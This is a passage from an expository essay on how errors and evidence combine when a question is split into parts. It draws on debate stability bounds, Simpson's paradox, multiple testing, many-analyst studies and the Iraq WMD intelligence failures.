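| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

These figures assume independent errors. If the errors in the 100-step argument always occurred together, all the steps would be right 99% of the time. If there were always exactly one wrong step, equally likely to be any of the 100, each step would still have a 99% chance of being right, but the argument would never be sound. So a judge who knows only that each step is 99% likely to be right can't tell whether the argument has a 99% chance of being sound or no chance.

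An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. The 37% is the chance that this particular argument is sound, and there may be another argument for the same conclusion, as there was for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Mathematicians had reasons to trust the classification besides the correctness of every line of the published proof, so they could reasonably remain much more confident in the theorem than in the proof.

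*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a related puzzle. An author believes every claim in a book and has good reasons for each, but apologises in the preface for the errors that must remain. The apology is also reasonable, since earlier books of the same kind have all contained errors. The author therefore believes each claim and also believes that at least one is false, and these beliefs can't all be correct. If the book makes 500 independent claims and each is 99.5% likely to be true, the chance that it contains no errors is only about 8%.

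Some philosophers respond by giving up the rule that someone who reasonably believes each of several claims should also believe that they are all true. Henry Kyburg rejected this rule because of a similar puzzle, in which it is reasonable to believe that any given ticket in a large lottery will lose, but not that every ticket will. Others keep the rule and conclude that, strictly speaking, the author should think each claim very probable but not believe it.

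A judge who accepts every leaf of a tree isn't automatically entitled to accept the top. The problem arises when a judge records a 99% probability as just "accepted", because the next person up the tree can't tell how much doubt was left. Cochrane's tool has a mild form of this weakness, because it rates a trial at low risk of bias when all five branches are at low risk. If "low risk" meant a 95% chance that a branch was sound, and the branches were independent, the chance that all five were sound would be only 77%.

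### Cables and crosswords

In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce complained that philosophers relied too much on single lines of argument. He thought they should copy the successful sciences and trust the number and variety of their arguments more than the conclusiveness of any one. Their reasoning should be more like a cable than a chain. A chain is no stronger than its weakest link, but the fibres of a cable can be very thin if they are numerous enough and closely connected.

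A chain of uncertain premises is usually weaker than its weakest link, so Peirce, if anything, understated the weakness of chains. If an argument depends on 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only 37%. Converging evidence, which Peirce compared to a cable, can be far stronger than any single piece of it. Suppose that ten independent pieces of evidence each favour a claim by only 2 to 1. Starting from even odds, one of them raises the probability to 67%, and all ten raise it to 99.9%. If three turn out to be worthless, the other seven still favour the claim by 128 to 1.

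The fibres in this calculation run side by side without touching. In real inquiries, the pieces of evidence often support each other as well as the conclusion. To describe this, the philosopher Susan Haack compares evidence to a crossword puzzle in *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993). The clues are like experience, and the entries already filled in are like background beliefs. How reasonable an entry is depends on three things:

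- how well its clue and the entries that cross it support it,
- how reasonable those other entries are, leaving aside any support they get from the entry in question,
- how much of the puzzle is complete.

Say the clue for 1 across is "big cat" (four letters). The answer could be LION or PUMA. The clue for 1 down, which starts in the same square, is "not high" (three letters), so the answer is probably LOW. That favours LION. But if the solver was unsure about LOW and wrote it in only because it fitted with LION, LOW can't then count as evidence for LION.

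The crossword comparison is meant to combine what is right in foundationalism and coherentism. Entries support each other, as a coherentist would expect, but the clues connect them to something outside the puzzle. The requirement to set aside borrowed support prevents the same evidence from being counted twice.

A judge can check a crossword entry without looking at the whole grid. To decide whether LION is right, the judge needs its clue, the letters that cross it, and some idea of how secure the crossing entries would be without it. The clue fits PUMA as well, but a judge who also knows that 1 down starts with L, and that this follows from 1 down's own clue, can choose LION and ignore the far corner of the puzzle. Working out how secure the crossing entries are can take a long search if they depend on many others.

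### Studies one at a time in *General Electric v. Joiner*

The question reached the US Supreme Court in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), a case about lung cancer. Robert Joiner was an electrician in Georgia who worked on transformers whose coolant sometimes turned out to contain PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. Joiner, who had also smoked, developed lung cancer and sued the manufacturers. His experts planned to testify that PCBs had probably contributed to the disease. The trial judge excluded their testimony, and the Supreme Court held that the judge was entitled to do so.

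The Court examined the studies one at a time and found something wrong with each. In the animal experiments, researchers injected infant mice with massive doses of PCBs, and the mice developed a different kind of cancer. Workers at an Italian factory had died of lung cancer more often than expected, but the researchers would not attribute this to PCBs. The increase among workers at an Illinois plant was not statistically significant. A Norwegian study of workers exposed to mineral oil didn't mention PCBs, and the people in a Japanese study had been exposed to other possible carcinogens. The Court concluded that a judge could reasonably find too large a gap between the data and the experts' opinion.

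Joiner's experts had said that they relied on the weight of all the evidence together. Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented in part, wrote that reaching a conclusion this way is not inherently unscientific. Haack developed the objection in *Proving Causation* (2008), arguing that several pieces of evidence can jointly justify a causal claim even if none could alone, particularly when they interlock. For example, an animal experiment is stronger evidence if other research has found a biological mechanism that humans share with the animals. If courts screen each item separately, they may exclude every part of a case that would have succeeded as a whole.

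Haack's general point is correct, as a numerical example shows. Suppose a claim starts with odds of 1 to 3, and four independent studies each favour it by 1.5 to 1. Any one study alone raises the probability from 25% to 33%, well short of "more likely than not", the usual standard in American civil cases. Together the four raise it to 63%, which meets that standard.

But this doesn't show that Joiner should have won. A study with a weak result still gives a claim some support, but even four studies that have no bearing on the claim give it none. The mismatch between the mice and a human electrician is the more serious kind of objection, because it questions whether the mouse evidence bears on the claim at all. Evidence about how PCBs affect both species might answer it, but somebody has to supply that evidence. The Supreme Court was also deciding only whether the trial judge had abused his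 discretion, not whether PCBs had contributed to Joiner's cancer.

Courts can also give too much weight to combined evidence. In *Oxendine v. Merrell Dow* (1986), an appeals court in Washington, D.C., reinstated a verdict against the maker of Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy. The court compared the expert's evidence to a mosaic whose pieces showed little separately but formed a picture together. Large studies later found no sign that the drug caused birth defects, and in 2013 American regulators approved a pill with the same active ingredients as Bendectin's final version.

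According to Haack's argument, the mistake in *Joiner* was to give each study a pass or a fail when the question was how strongly it supported the claim. Examining the studies one at a time wasn't the real problem, since somebody has to read each of them and the flaws the Court listed were relevant. Someone assessing a single study can report how strongly it supports the claim and what that strength depends on, and leave the decision to whoever combines the reports.

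### How far small doubts can spread

The concept of *stability* makes part of the contrast between chains and cables precise. An argument is stable if its conclusion is unlikely to change when each of its subclaims has a small chance of being wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines stability for a version of debate, but the definition applies to any argument that combines answers to subquestions by a fixed rule.

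Start with the correct answers to all the subquestions and the conclusion that follows from them. Now let some answers be wrong at random, with the restriction that each has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε and every pattern of errors that obeys the restriction,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

The argument's stability constant is the smallest ρ for which this holds. If the constant is low, small doubts about the parts can produce only a small doubt about the whole.

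Suppose a conclusion requires all of q claims, and all of them are true. The conclusion changes if at least one answer is wrong. The probability of that is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities, which is qε, so the constant is at most q. It can't be lower, because exactly one answer might be wrong, with each equally likely to be the one. Each answer is then wrong with probability 1/q, and the conclusion changes with probability 1, which is q times 1/q. For a chain of 100 claims the constant is therefore 100, so a 1% chance of error in each answer can be enough to make the conclusion wrong every time.

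(If one of the claims is actually false, the constant drops to 1. To reach the wrong conclusion, the judge would have to make a mistake about that very claim. Arguments that need every premise are therefore fragile when they succeed but hard to rescue when they fail.)

Now suppose the question is whether most studies of a drug found that it works, and 200 of 300 studies are in favour. The majority disappears only if at least 50 of those 200 are wrong, which would leave 150 on each side. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the average number of wrong ones is at most 200ε. The probability that at least 50 are wrong is then at most 200ε ÷ 50 = 4ε, since a higher probability would push the average above 200ε.

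This limit is reached, for example, when ε is 1/4 and exactly 50 of the 200 studies, chosen at random, are always wrong. Each study then has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, and the majority disappears every time, so the probability of losing it is 1, or 4 times 1/4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the same constant of 4 for any large body of studies in which two thirds are in favour. This constant doesn't grow with the number of studies, whereas a chain's constant grows with every link.

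The constant depends on how large the majority is. If the share in favour is s, the same reasoning gives s ÷ (s − ½), which is 6 for a 60% majority and 51 for a 51% majority. A 51% majority is therefore about as fragile as a chain of 51 claims, even though it looks like converging evidence.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, optimistically, that the relevant problems might either depend precisely on each subclaim, as mathematical proofs do, or rest on noisy evidence, as much of science does. Lean could then handle the proofs. But many empirical arguments also contain chains of premises. A serious fault in the dexamethasone trial's randomisation, death count or analysis could be enough to undermine the case for the drug.

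Stability also doesn't assume the independent errors that give Peirce's cable its strength. With three studies that all agree, the majority is wrong if at least two are, and the constant is 1.5, compared with 1 for a single study. By this measure, relying on three studies is slightly riskier than relying on one, because the definition allows for the worst pattern of errors, in which the studies are wrong in pairs. If each study had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

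An earlier version of the paper set its limits on conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. The corrected definition limits only how often each answer is wrong overall, so errors can be correlated in any way. In the example with 300 studies, the worst case was one in which 50 of them failed at once. The guarantee therefore holds under any correlation, as long as each study is very unlikely to be wrong.

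A flaw that affects every study can make that condition false. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all the researchers used the same faulty method of diagnosis, which would reverse their results. Each of the four studies then has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. These chances add up to at least 120%, so the limit no longer rules anything out. A judge who reads one study at a time may well put its chance of error at 1%, because the method looks normal and every other study uses it.

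Making the shared flaw a separate subquestion helps. If the flaw has probability δ, and each study has a probability of at most ε of being wrong when the flaw is absent, the majority fails with a probability of at most δ + 4ε. With a 5% chance of a shared flaw and a 1% chance of other errors, this bound is 9%. If the judge instead includes the flaw in each study's error probability, each study has about a 6% chance of being wrong, and the bound rises to 24%. The evidence is the same, but the second calculation counts the flaw four times. Avoiding this requires someone to think of asking about the flaw separately.

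## Statistical examples: sound results and a wrong conclusion

Someone could find a faulty method of diagnosis by examining one study closely enough. Some statistical examples contain no such error. Every number in the report is correct, but the conclusion is wrong because the report leaves something out.

### Two treatments for kidney stones

In 1986 a group of British doctors compared ways of removing kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients, and a newer method, which removes the stone through a small puncture in the back, succeeded in 83%. The newer method looks better until one separates the patients by the size of their stones:

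| | Open surgery | Puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better for small stones and for large ones, but worse overall. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*, after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson’s Paradox in Clinical Research*, trace it to Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903.

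The reversal happened because large stones are harder to treat and the doctors used open surgery mostly on those. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* compares the effect of stone size with the effect of treatment. Across both treatments, the success rate was 88% for small stones and 72% for large ones, a gap of 16 percentage points, while the gap between the treatments was only 5 points. Treating a larger share of small stones was therefore enough to put the puncture method ahead overall.

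To correct for this, we can calculate each treatment's success rate as if both had been used on the same mix of small and large stones. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones. With that mix, open surgery would have succeeded in 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 73%, or about 83% of cases, and the puncture method in about 78%. This almost exactly reverses the original overall rates. *Causal Confirmation Measures* uses the same weighting and also concludes that open surgery was better.

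The overall figures are sometimes a better guide than the more detailed table. Suppose the numbers stay the same, but the rows are now "no infection after treatment" and "infection after treatment", and a coin toss decided who got which treatment. Open surgery then led to infections in 263 of 350 patients, and the puncture method in only 80 of 350. Comparing patients within each row would ignore the puncture method's main advantage, that it causes fewer infections. Someone choosing a treatment should now go by the overall figures, which are 83% for the puncture method and 78% for open surgery.

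So the right table depends on whether the extra variable influenced the choice of treatment or resulted from it, and neither table shows which. Stone size came first, because patients have their stones before anybody treats them. Even then, a judge can't be sure that stone size is the only difference that matters. Perhaps the two groups also differed in age, and separating them by age would reverse the result again. Random assignment, as in the dexamethasone trial, guards against this even for differences nobody has thought of.

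### Twenty tests and one report

A *null hypothesis* is usually the hypothesis that there is no effect. A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result *significant* if its p-value is below 0.05.

Suppose a researcher tests twenty treatments, none of which works. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all twenty find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance of at least one significant result. The researcher can publish that result with accurate data and a correctly calculated p-value. The problem is that the paper leaves out the other nineteen tests, so a reader who checks it will find nothing wrong.

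The missing tests greatly affect the strength of the evidence. Suppose a treatment that works has an 80% chance of producing a significant result, and one that doesn't work has a 5% chance. A significant result from a single planned test then favours "it works" over "it doesn't" by 16 to 1. Now suppose the researcher tests twenty treatments and announces any significant result. The chance of an announcement is 64% if none of them works and 92% if exactly one does, so an announcement favours "exactly one works" over "none works" by only 1.4 to 1.

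A reader who knows the number of tests can correct for it. With a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025 for each test, the chance of at least one false positive among the twenty falls back to just under 5%.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the same problem can arise when researchers run a single test, if the data influenced which test they ran. Asking how many tests they ran would not reveal this. In one of their examples, researchers look for a difference in mathematical skill between political partisans. They might find it only among men or only among women, and either finding could seem to support their theory. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, an economics student, Michael Wiebe, asks why this isn't just multiple testing. The difference is that these researchers may have run only one test, but would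 have run others if the data had looked different.

For example, a researcher might plot the results for men and for women, see which group shows the clearer difference, and test only that group. If there is no real difference in either, the chance of a significant result is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%, even though the researcher would truthfully report running only one test. With five groups to choose from, it would be 23%.

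*Questions about too good to be true* (Gelman 2014) discusses a study of the colours women wear at different times in their menstrual cycle. The researchers hadn't registered a plan, and they had choices about which cases to exclude, which comparisons to make and which colours to count. Gelman argues that these choices could depend on the data even if the researchers weren't fishing for results and were only following their general hypothesis. A judge would need to know what they would have done with different data. A record of their work doesn't contain that, and the researchers may not know it themselves.

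### Nine heads and three tails

Someone tosses a coin twelve times and gets nine heads and three tails. Is the coin biased towards heads? *The likelihood principle*, a textbook chapter that takes the example from a 1976 paper by Lindley and Phillips, notes that to work out how probable the data were, we need to know both the count and how the experimenter decided when to stop.

- **Twelve tosses planned.** The p-value is the chance that a fair coin gives at least nine heads in twelve tosses. Of the 4,096 possible sequences, 299 do, so the p-value is 0.073.
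- **Tossing until the third tail.** The p-value is now the chance of at least nine heads before the third tail. This happens when the first eleven tosses include at most two tails, which is true of 67 of the 2,048 sequences, so the p-value is 0.033.

The same tosses are significant under one plan and not under the other. Many statisticians find this absurd, since the experimenter's plan doesn't affect how the coin lands.

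The *likelihood principle* is the view that all the relevant information from an experiment lies in how probable the actual data are under each hypothesis. If the chance of heads is θ, the probability of the result is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the second. The 220 or the 55 cancels out when we compare two values of θ, so the tosses favour θ = 3/4 over θ = 1/2, for example, by 4.8 to 1 under either plan. On this view the evidence is the same, and the p-values differ only because they also depend on results that never happened, such as ten heads. Phenomenal World's *Can you bias a coin?* quotes the Bayesian philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who go further and write that judgements of significance "carry no inductive meaning at all".

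*Error statisticians*, such as Mayo, judge evidence by how often the method that produced it would lead to error. Their best example is a researcher who keeps checking the data and stops as soon as the result is significant. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of a false positive is about 14% instead of 5%, and a researcher who can keep checking indefinitely is certain to get one eventually. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), a post on Mayo's blog, therefore argues that stopping rules affect how well a test distinguishes true hypotheses from false ones, and so are not only about the experimenter's intentions.

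Defenders of the likelihood principle have a good answer to part of this. If the null hypothesis is true and the researcher compares it with one alternative chosen in advance, the chance of ever reaching odds of 20 to 1 against it is at most 1 in 20, whatever the stopping rule, so stopping at a convenient moment can't often produce strong misleading evidence. But the guarantee fails if the researcher picks the alternative after seeing the data, and the dispute is then about forking paths again. The post on Mayo's blog raises this case too, and compares it to searching many places for a new particle, which physicists correct for.

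Backe (1999), in *The Likelihood Principle and the Reliability of Experiments*, suggests as a compromise that the stopping rule still helps us assess how reliable an experiment is, as judged before anyone runs it. This seems right, so a judge may have a use for the stopping rule even if the likelihood principle is true. The disagreement also affects what counts as a separable answer. Someone who wants to know about the coin needs only the record of the tosses if the likelihood principle is true, but also needs the plan if the error statisticians are right.

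### Many analysts with the same data

In the kidney-stone example, two analysts could reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Researchers have measured how often something like this happens by giving many teams the same dataset and question. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams (61 analysts) whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The data covered 2,053 players in four European leagues and more than 146,000 player-referee pairs.

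Each team reported an odds ratio, which is the odds of a red card for a dark-skinned player divided by the odds for a light-skinned one. The ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant effect in the expected direction, and nine found no significant effect. Across all the teams, the analyses adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors, such as a player's position. Neither the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, nor the teams' ratings of each other's work explained much of the spread.

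One explanation is that the question was vague. It could mean, for instance, whether dark-skinned players get more red cards, or whether they get more for the same behaviour. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* describes a reanalysis in which sociologists found that the teams had interpreted the question in four ways, and attributed the spread in answers to its vagueness. If that is right, a clearer subquestion should narrow that spread.

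Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tested this with 146 teams. Each team estimated how DACA, an American programme that lets some immigrants who arrived illegally as children stay and work, affected the chance that eligible people worked full-time. Every team did the task three times. The first time, they could design the study as they liked. The second time, the organisers specified which people to compare, and the third time they also supplied data they had already cleaned. The table shows the width of the middle half of the answers:

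| Task | Estimated effect | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice of design | 3.1 percentage points | 295,187 people |
| Same design | 4.0 points | 29,144 people |
| Same design and cleaned data | 2.4 points | Effectively 0 |

Specifying the comparison didn't bring the estimates closer together, largely because some teams didn't follow the instructions exactly. Giving the teams cleaned data helped more, though the drop in the estimates' variance was not statistically significant. Peer review between the rounds had no effect on the results. Most reviewers would probably ask about a paper's design before asking about its data preparation.

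These studies can make disagreement look worse than it is. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Nate Breznau and colleagues had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of the teams' estimates, 25% were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest weren't significant. But Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, point out that 90% of the standardised estimates were between −0.037 and 0.037, so nearly all of the estimated effects were tiny. Reporting only whether each estimate was significant would have made this agreement look like a conflict.

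AI systems have now made such studies easy to run. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses. The middle half of the agents' estimates of the trend in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Almost all of this spread came from whether they measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the spread was at most 0.25 points. But for three of the other five hypotheses, no single choice explained even a quarter of the variance. Reviews by other AI agents left the disagreement almost unchanged. It shrank sharply when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but mostly because they copied those reports.

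Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 AI analyses of three datasets and told every analyst exactly which quantity to estimate. A separate AI auditor read the record of each run and rejected a third of the runs. The results of the approved analyses still differed, in one dataset even in the direction of the effect. Analysts encouraged to search for support found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than analysts who were told the hypothesis was implausible. The auditor rejected many of the most aggressive searches, which narrowed this gap but did not close it.

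An auditor who checks each run separately also can't see how many runs there were. If 30% of defensible analyses support a claim, someone who commissions five has an 83% chance of getting at least one that supports it, and can publish that one with the auditor's approval. This is the same problem as the twenty tests, except that every analysis uses the same data and the problem can arise without anyone making a mistake.

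### The requirement of total evidence

The *requirement of total evidence*, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed in the 1940s, explains what goes wrong in these cases. It requires anyone judging how probable a hypothesis is to use all the relevant evidence they have. A conclusion drawn from part of the evidence may be correct relative to that part. Given only the overall figures, the puncture method is more likely to have succeeded, but someone who also knows the stone sizes shouldn't rely on that conclusion. Mathematical proofs don't need such a rule, because new evidence can't make a valid step invalid.

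A judge can meet the requirement without reading everything, because a summary that screens off the evidence behind it is enough. But the requirement applies only to the evidence a person *has*, so a judge who sees a single significant result can meet it fully and still be misled. Whoever decides what the judge sees must make sure that nothing relevant is missing. The judge can partly compensate for missing evidence by treating the selection as evidence too. If researchers announce only their successes, a judge who knows this should weigh an announcement at 1.4 to 1 rather than 16 to 1, even without seeing the failed tests.

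### Which remedies would work

*Preregistration* means recording the plan of a study before seeing the data. It works best for forking paths and stopping rules, where the missing information is the plan itself. It can also expose missing tests if someone compares the register with the published paper. But it wouldn't have helped in the kidney stone example, because the doctors could have registered the overall comparison and carried it out as planned. It also doesn't show whether a different reasonable plan would have given a different answer. The 29 teams that analyzed the football data could all have preregistered and still disagreed.

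Sharing the data would help in the kidney stone example if the file included the stone sizes and the reader knew how to use them. It wouldn't reveal the stopping rule, because both plans could have produced the same file if the twelfth toss was a tail. It also wouldn't reveal nineteen unpublished tests on other data.

Shared data also needs to include the raw data. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* that independent teams could fully reproduce 58% of the journal articles they checked when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28% when they started from the raw data. Bishop (2026) explains in *Trust in data* that even when every figure reproduces, the conclusions may be unjustified if the data are flawed or the analysis doesn't suit the question.

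Gao and Xiao found this in practice when they had AI agents reassess ten published studies. The agents reproduced the original estimates in all ten, then tried other analyses that a separate agent had approved as valid. In one study, 77% of these analyses pointed in the same direction as the published result, but none was significant under the method judged appropriate in the assessment. In another, the agents rejected the study's subsample because it was chosen using something that happened after the treatment, which is like treating infections as if they were stone sizes.

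Modrák (2026), in *Multiverse analysis, abdication of responsibility and manufacturing of doubt*, warns that people who try many analyses can discredit a sound result by including poor ones, and proposes judging such a collection by its worst analysis. The concern is realistic. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes five cases in which experts examined an alternative analysis that an AI agent had flagged. Two of the alternatives seemed to change the conclusion substantially, but the experts thought both were probably less defensible than the original. So counting how many analyses agree isn't enough, and somebody still has to judge the alternatives.

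When analysts disagree because a subquestion is ambiguous, a more precise one can remove much of the disagreement. Asking "Did trading volume in dollars change?" would have removed nearly all of the spread in Gao and Xiao's volume estimates. When Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the full documented method of one of the human teams that had analyzed the football data, the new estimates clustered around that team's result. For the kidney stones, the better question is "Would the same patients have done better with the other treatment?" With this wording, it is clear that the overall success rates aren't an answer, but answering the question still requires causal knowledge from outside the data.

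Checking a conclusion also takes someone who knows what to ask. In the ten studies that Gao and Xiao reassessed, the published texts mostly didn't mention the choices that could most easily overturn the conclusions. A judge with only the text could have carefully questioned every step in it and still missed those choices.

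## Intelligence analysis and expert judgement

Intelligence agencies already split hard questions into parts. Officers collect reports from sources, analysts turn the reports into judgements, and other analysts combine those judgements into an answer for political leaders, who rarely see the reports. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies used this process to produce a National Intelligence Estimate, which summed up their views on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no biological weapons, no substantial chemical stockpile, and no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild the nuclear programme.

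Two inquiries examined what had gone wrong, and both blamed *layering*. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004, and the WMD Commission, appointed by President George W. Bush, published its *Case Study* in 2005. The Senate committee uses "layering" to mean building an assessment mainly on earlier judgements, with little new reporting. It considers this legitimate as long as the new assessment carries forward the uncertainty of the old ones.

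The 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq said that the country probably had between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agents, much of it added in the past year. The claim of a recent increase rested on a judgement that Iraq had been moving chemical weapons between depots in the spring of 2002. That in turn rested on a judgement that a certain kind of tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons. If three such inferences each had a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be only about one in three. A later review concluded that the activity was probably ordinary military maintenance and supply. The agencies had also more than doubled their satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites, and the analysts didn't know how much it had grown, so some of the apparent increase in activity may have appeared only because more pictures were taken.

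### Curveball

The biological part of the estimate depended mostly on one man. An Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. That service wouldn't let the Americans question him but passed on what he said, and between January 2000 and September 2001 an American military intelligence service distributed almost 100 reports from him. Over the same period and the following year, the agencies' wording became much more confident:

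| Date | What the agencies or their director said |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Iraq is "probably continuing work to develop and produce" biological agents |
| December 2000 | "Credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq has produced them, but "we cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | "We know" that Iraq has developed mobile units for producing them |
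| October 2002 | Iraq "has" biological weapons (high confidence) |

Curveball's reports were the main reason for the change. Three other sources each supplied one report about mobile factories. One later recanted. The agencies had already identified another as a fabricator, but nobody had withdrawn his report, so it went into the estimate. Curveball turned out to be a fabricator too, and the CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

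Curveball's reports on biological weapons also influenced the analysts working on chemical weapons. A senior analyst told the WMD Commission that they had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq didn't have much of a chemical programme, until the reports pushed them the other way. They reasoned that if Iraq was making and hiding biological weapons, it was probably doing the same with chemical ones. That inference is sensible, and a judge who checked only that step should have accepted it. But a reader of the estimate couldn't tell that the two findings now depended partly on the same source.

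The estimate called Curveball a defector whom the agencies deemed "credible". The analysts apparently meant that the factories he described were technically feasible, but an ordinary reader would take the word to mean that he was reliable. Readers therefore could not use the biological finding properly without knowing that it came almost entirely from one source and that no American agency had been able to question him.

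Doubts about Curveball did not pass easily in the other direction. According to a CIA division chief, a representative of the foreign service warned him in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be making things up. He passed the warning on, but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed that the agencies had other sources for the same claims. The warning was an undermining defeater, but he didn't know how much it undermined.

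Bad communication doesn't explain everything, though. The CIA analysts who worked on biological weapons knew about several earlier warnings and believed Curveball anyway, partly because his story fitted what they expected. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile factories used. The analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites, which wasn't absurd, since Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before 1991. They faced the choice Duhem described. When a prediction failed, they kept the hypothesis and gave up an auxiliary assumption, that the pictures showed the site as it normally was.

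A CIA memorandum went further and took years of "fruitless searches" by United Nations inspectors as a sign that the factories were well hidden. This gets the probabilities wrong. If there are no factories, inspectors will find none, unless they mistake something else for one. If there are well-hidden factories, inspectors will probably miss them but might find one. So a fruitless search can only be evidence against the factories' existence, even if very weak evidence. If each search had a 90% chance of missing them, and the searches were independent, ten failures would cut the odds that they existed to about a third of what they were before.

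### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Iraq had also tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Both said that without the tubes they would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy, which had the government's nuclear experts, thought the tubes were not for centrifuges, but that Iraq's other activities were enough to support the same conclusion.

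| | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough? | Was Iraq rebuilding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | No | Yes |
| Department of Energy | No | Yes | Yes |

The estimate reported that "most agencies" believed Iraq was rebuilding its programme. But someone who trusted the Department of Energy about the tubes and the CIA about the other evidence would have concluded that the case was too weak. The agencies agreed on the main question but disagreed about both reasons for the answer. The damage came from combining their answers into a count of agencies, which hid this disagreement. Decomposition would have helped here, because asking the agencies the smaller questions separately and reporting their answers would have exposed it.

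### Looking for weak assumptions

The agencies already had procedures for challenging a common view, such as appointing a devil's advocate, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that nobody had used them to test whether Iraq had active weapons programmes. A senior official told the committee that outside reviewers would only have formed an "amen chorus". After the inquiries, American agencies made much wider use of *structured analytic techniques*, set procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased.

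One of them is the *key assumptions check*. In the version in the US government's *Tradecraft Primer* (2009), analysts write down their main judgement and list the premises, including unstated ones, that must be true for it to hold. They then ask why each premise must be true and what information would show that it isn't. The primer applies this to the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, when investigators were looking for a white man acting alone, possibly in a white van. The killers were two black men in a blue car. Listing the assumptions would have shown that the belief about the van rested on eyewitness reports, in a city where white vans were common.

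In Duhem's terms, this is a search for auxiliary hypotheses. For the Iraq estimate, the list should have included "Curveball is telling the truth" and "Iraq would not destroy its weapons and then obstruct the inspectors". But writing an assumption down doesn't make anyone doubt it. Saddam Hussein had destroyed his stockpiles and kept people guessing, because he wanted both to escape sanctions and to look strong. The WMD Commission thought more attention to Iraqi politics would probably not have changed the agencies' conclusion, because the experts on Saddam's regime did not expect this behaviour either.

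### The analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known structured technique is the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, or ACH, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed to stop analysts from looking only for support for their favourite explanation. The analyst lists all the plausible hypotheses and the relevant evidence, and puts them in a matrix. Each cell gets a rating from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). With invented ratings, a small matrix for the aluminium tubes might look like this:

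| Evidence | Centrifuges | Rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq used front companies to buy goods of this kind | +1 | +1 |
| Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets | +1 | +1 |
| The tubes matched those in Iraq's known rockets in size and material | −1 | +2 |
| Army experts said the tubes were more precise than rockets needed | +1 | −2 |
| **Total of the negative ratings** | **−1** | **−2** |

The analyst then removes rows that don't help distinguish the hypotheses. Here those are the first two, because Iraq also used front companies for harmless goods and would have said "rockets" in either case. Next the analyst adds up only the negative ratings and ranks first the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which in this example is centrifuges.

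Next, the analyst asks whether the ranking would change if an important piece of evidence were wrong. Without the army experts' opinion, rockets would score 0 and come out ahead. The conclusion therefore depends on that opinion, which the analyst should check first. The experts later told the WMD Commission that they had not known how precise the tubes needed to be for Iraq's rockets or for the Italian rocket on which Iraq's was based. Finally, the analyst reports the conclusion and lists future observations that would support or count against it.

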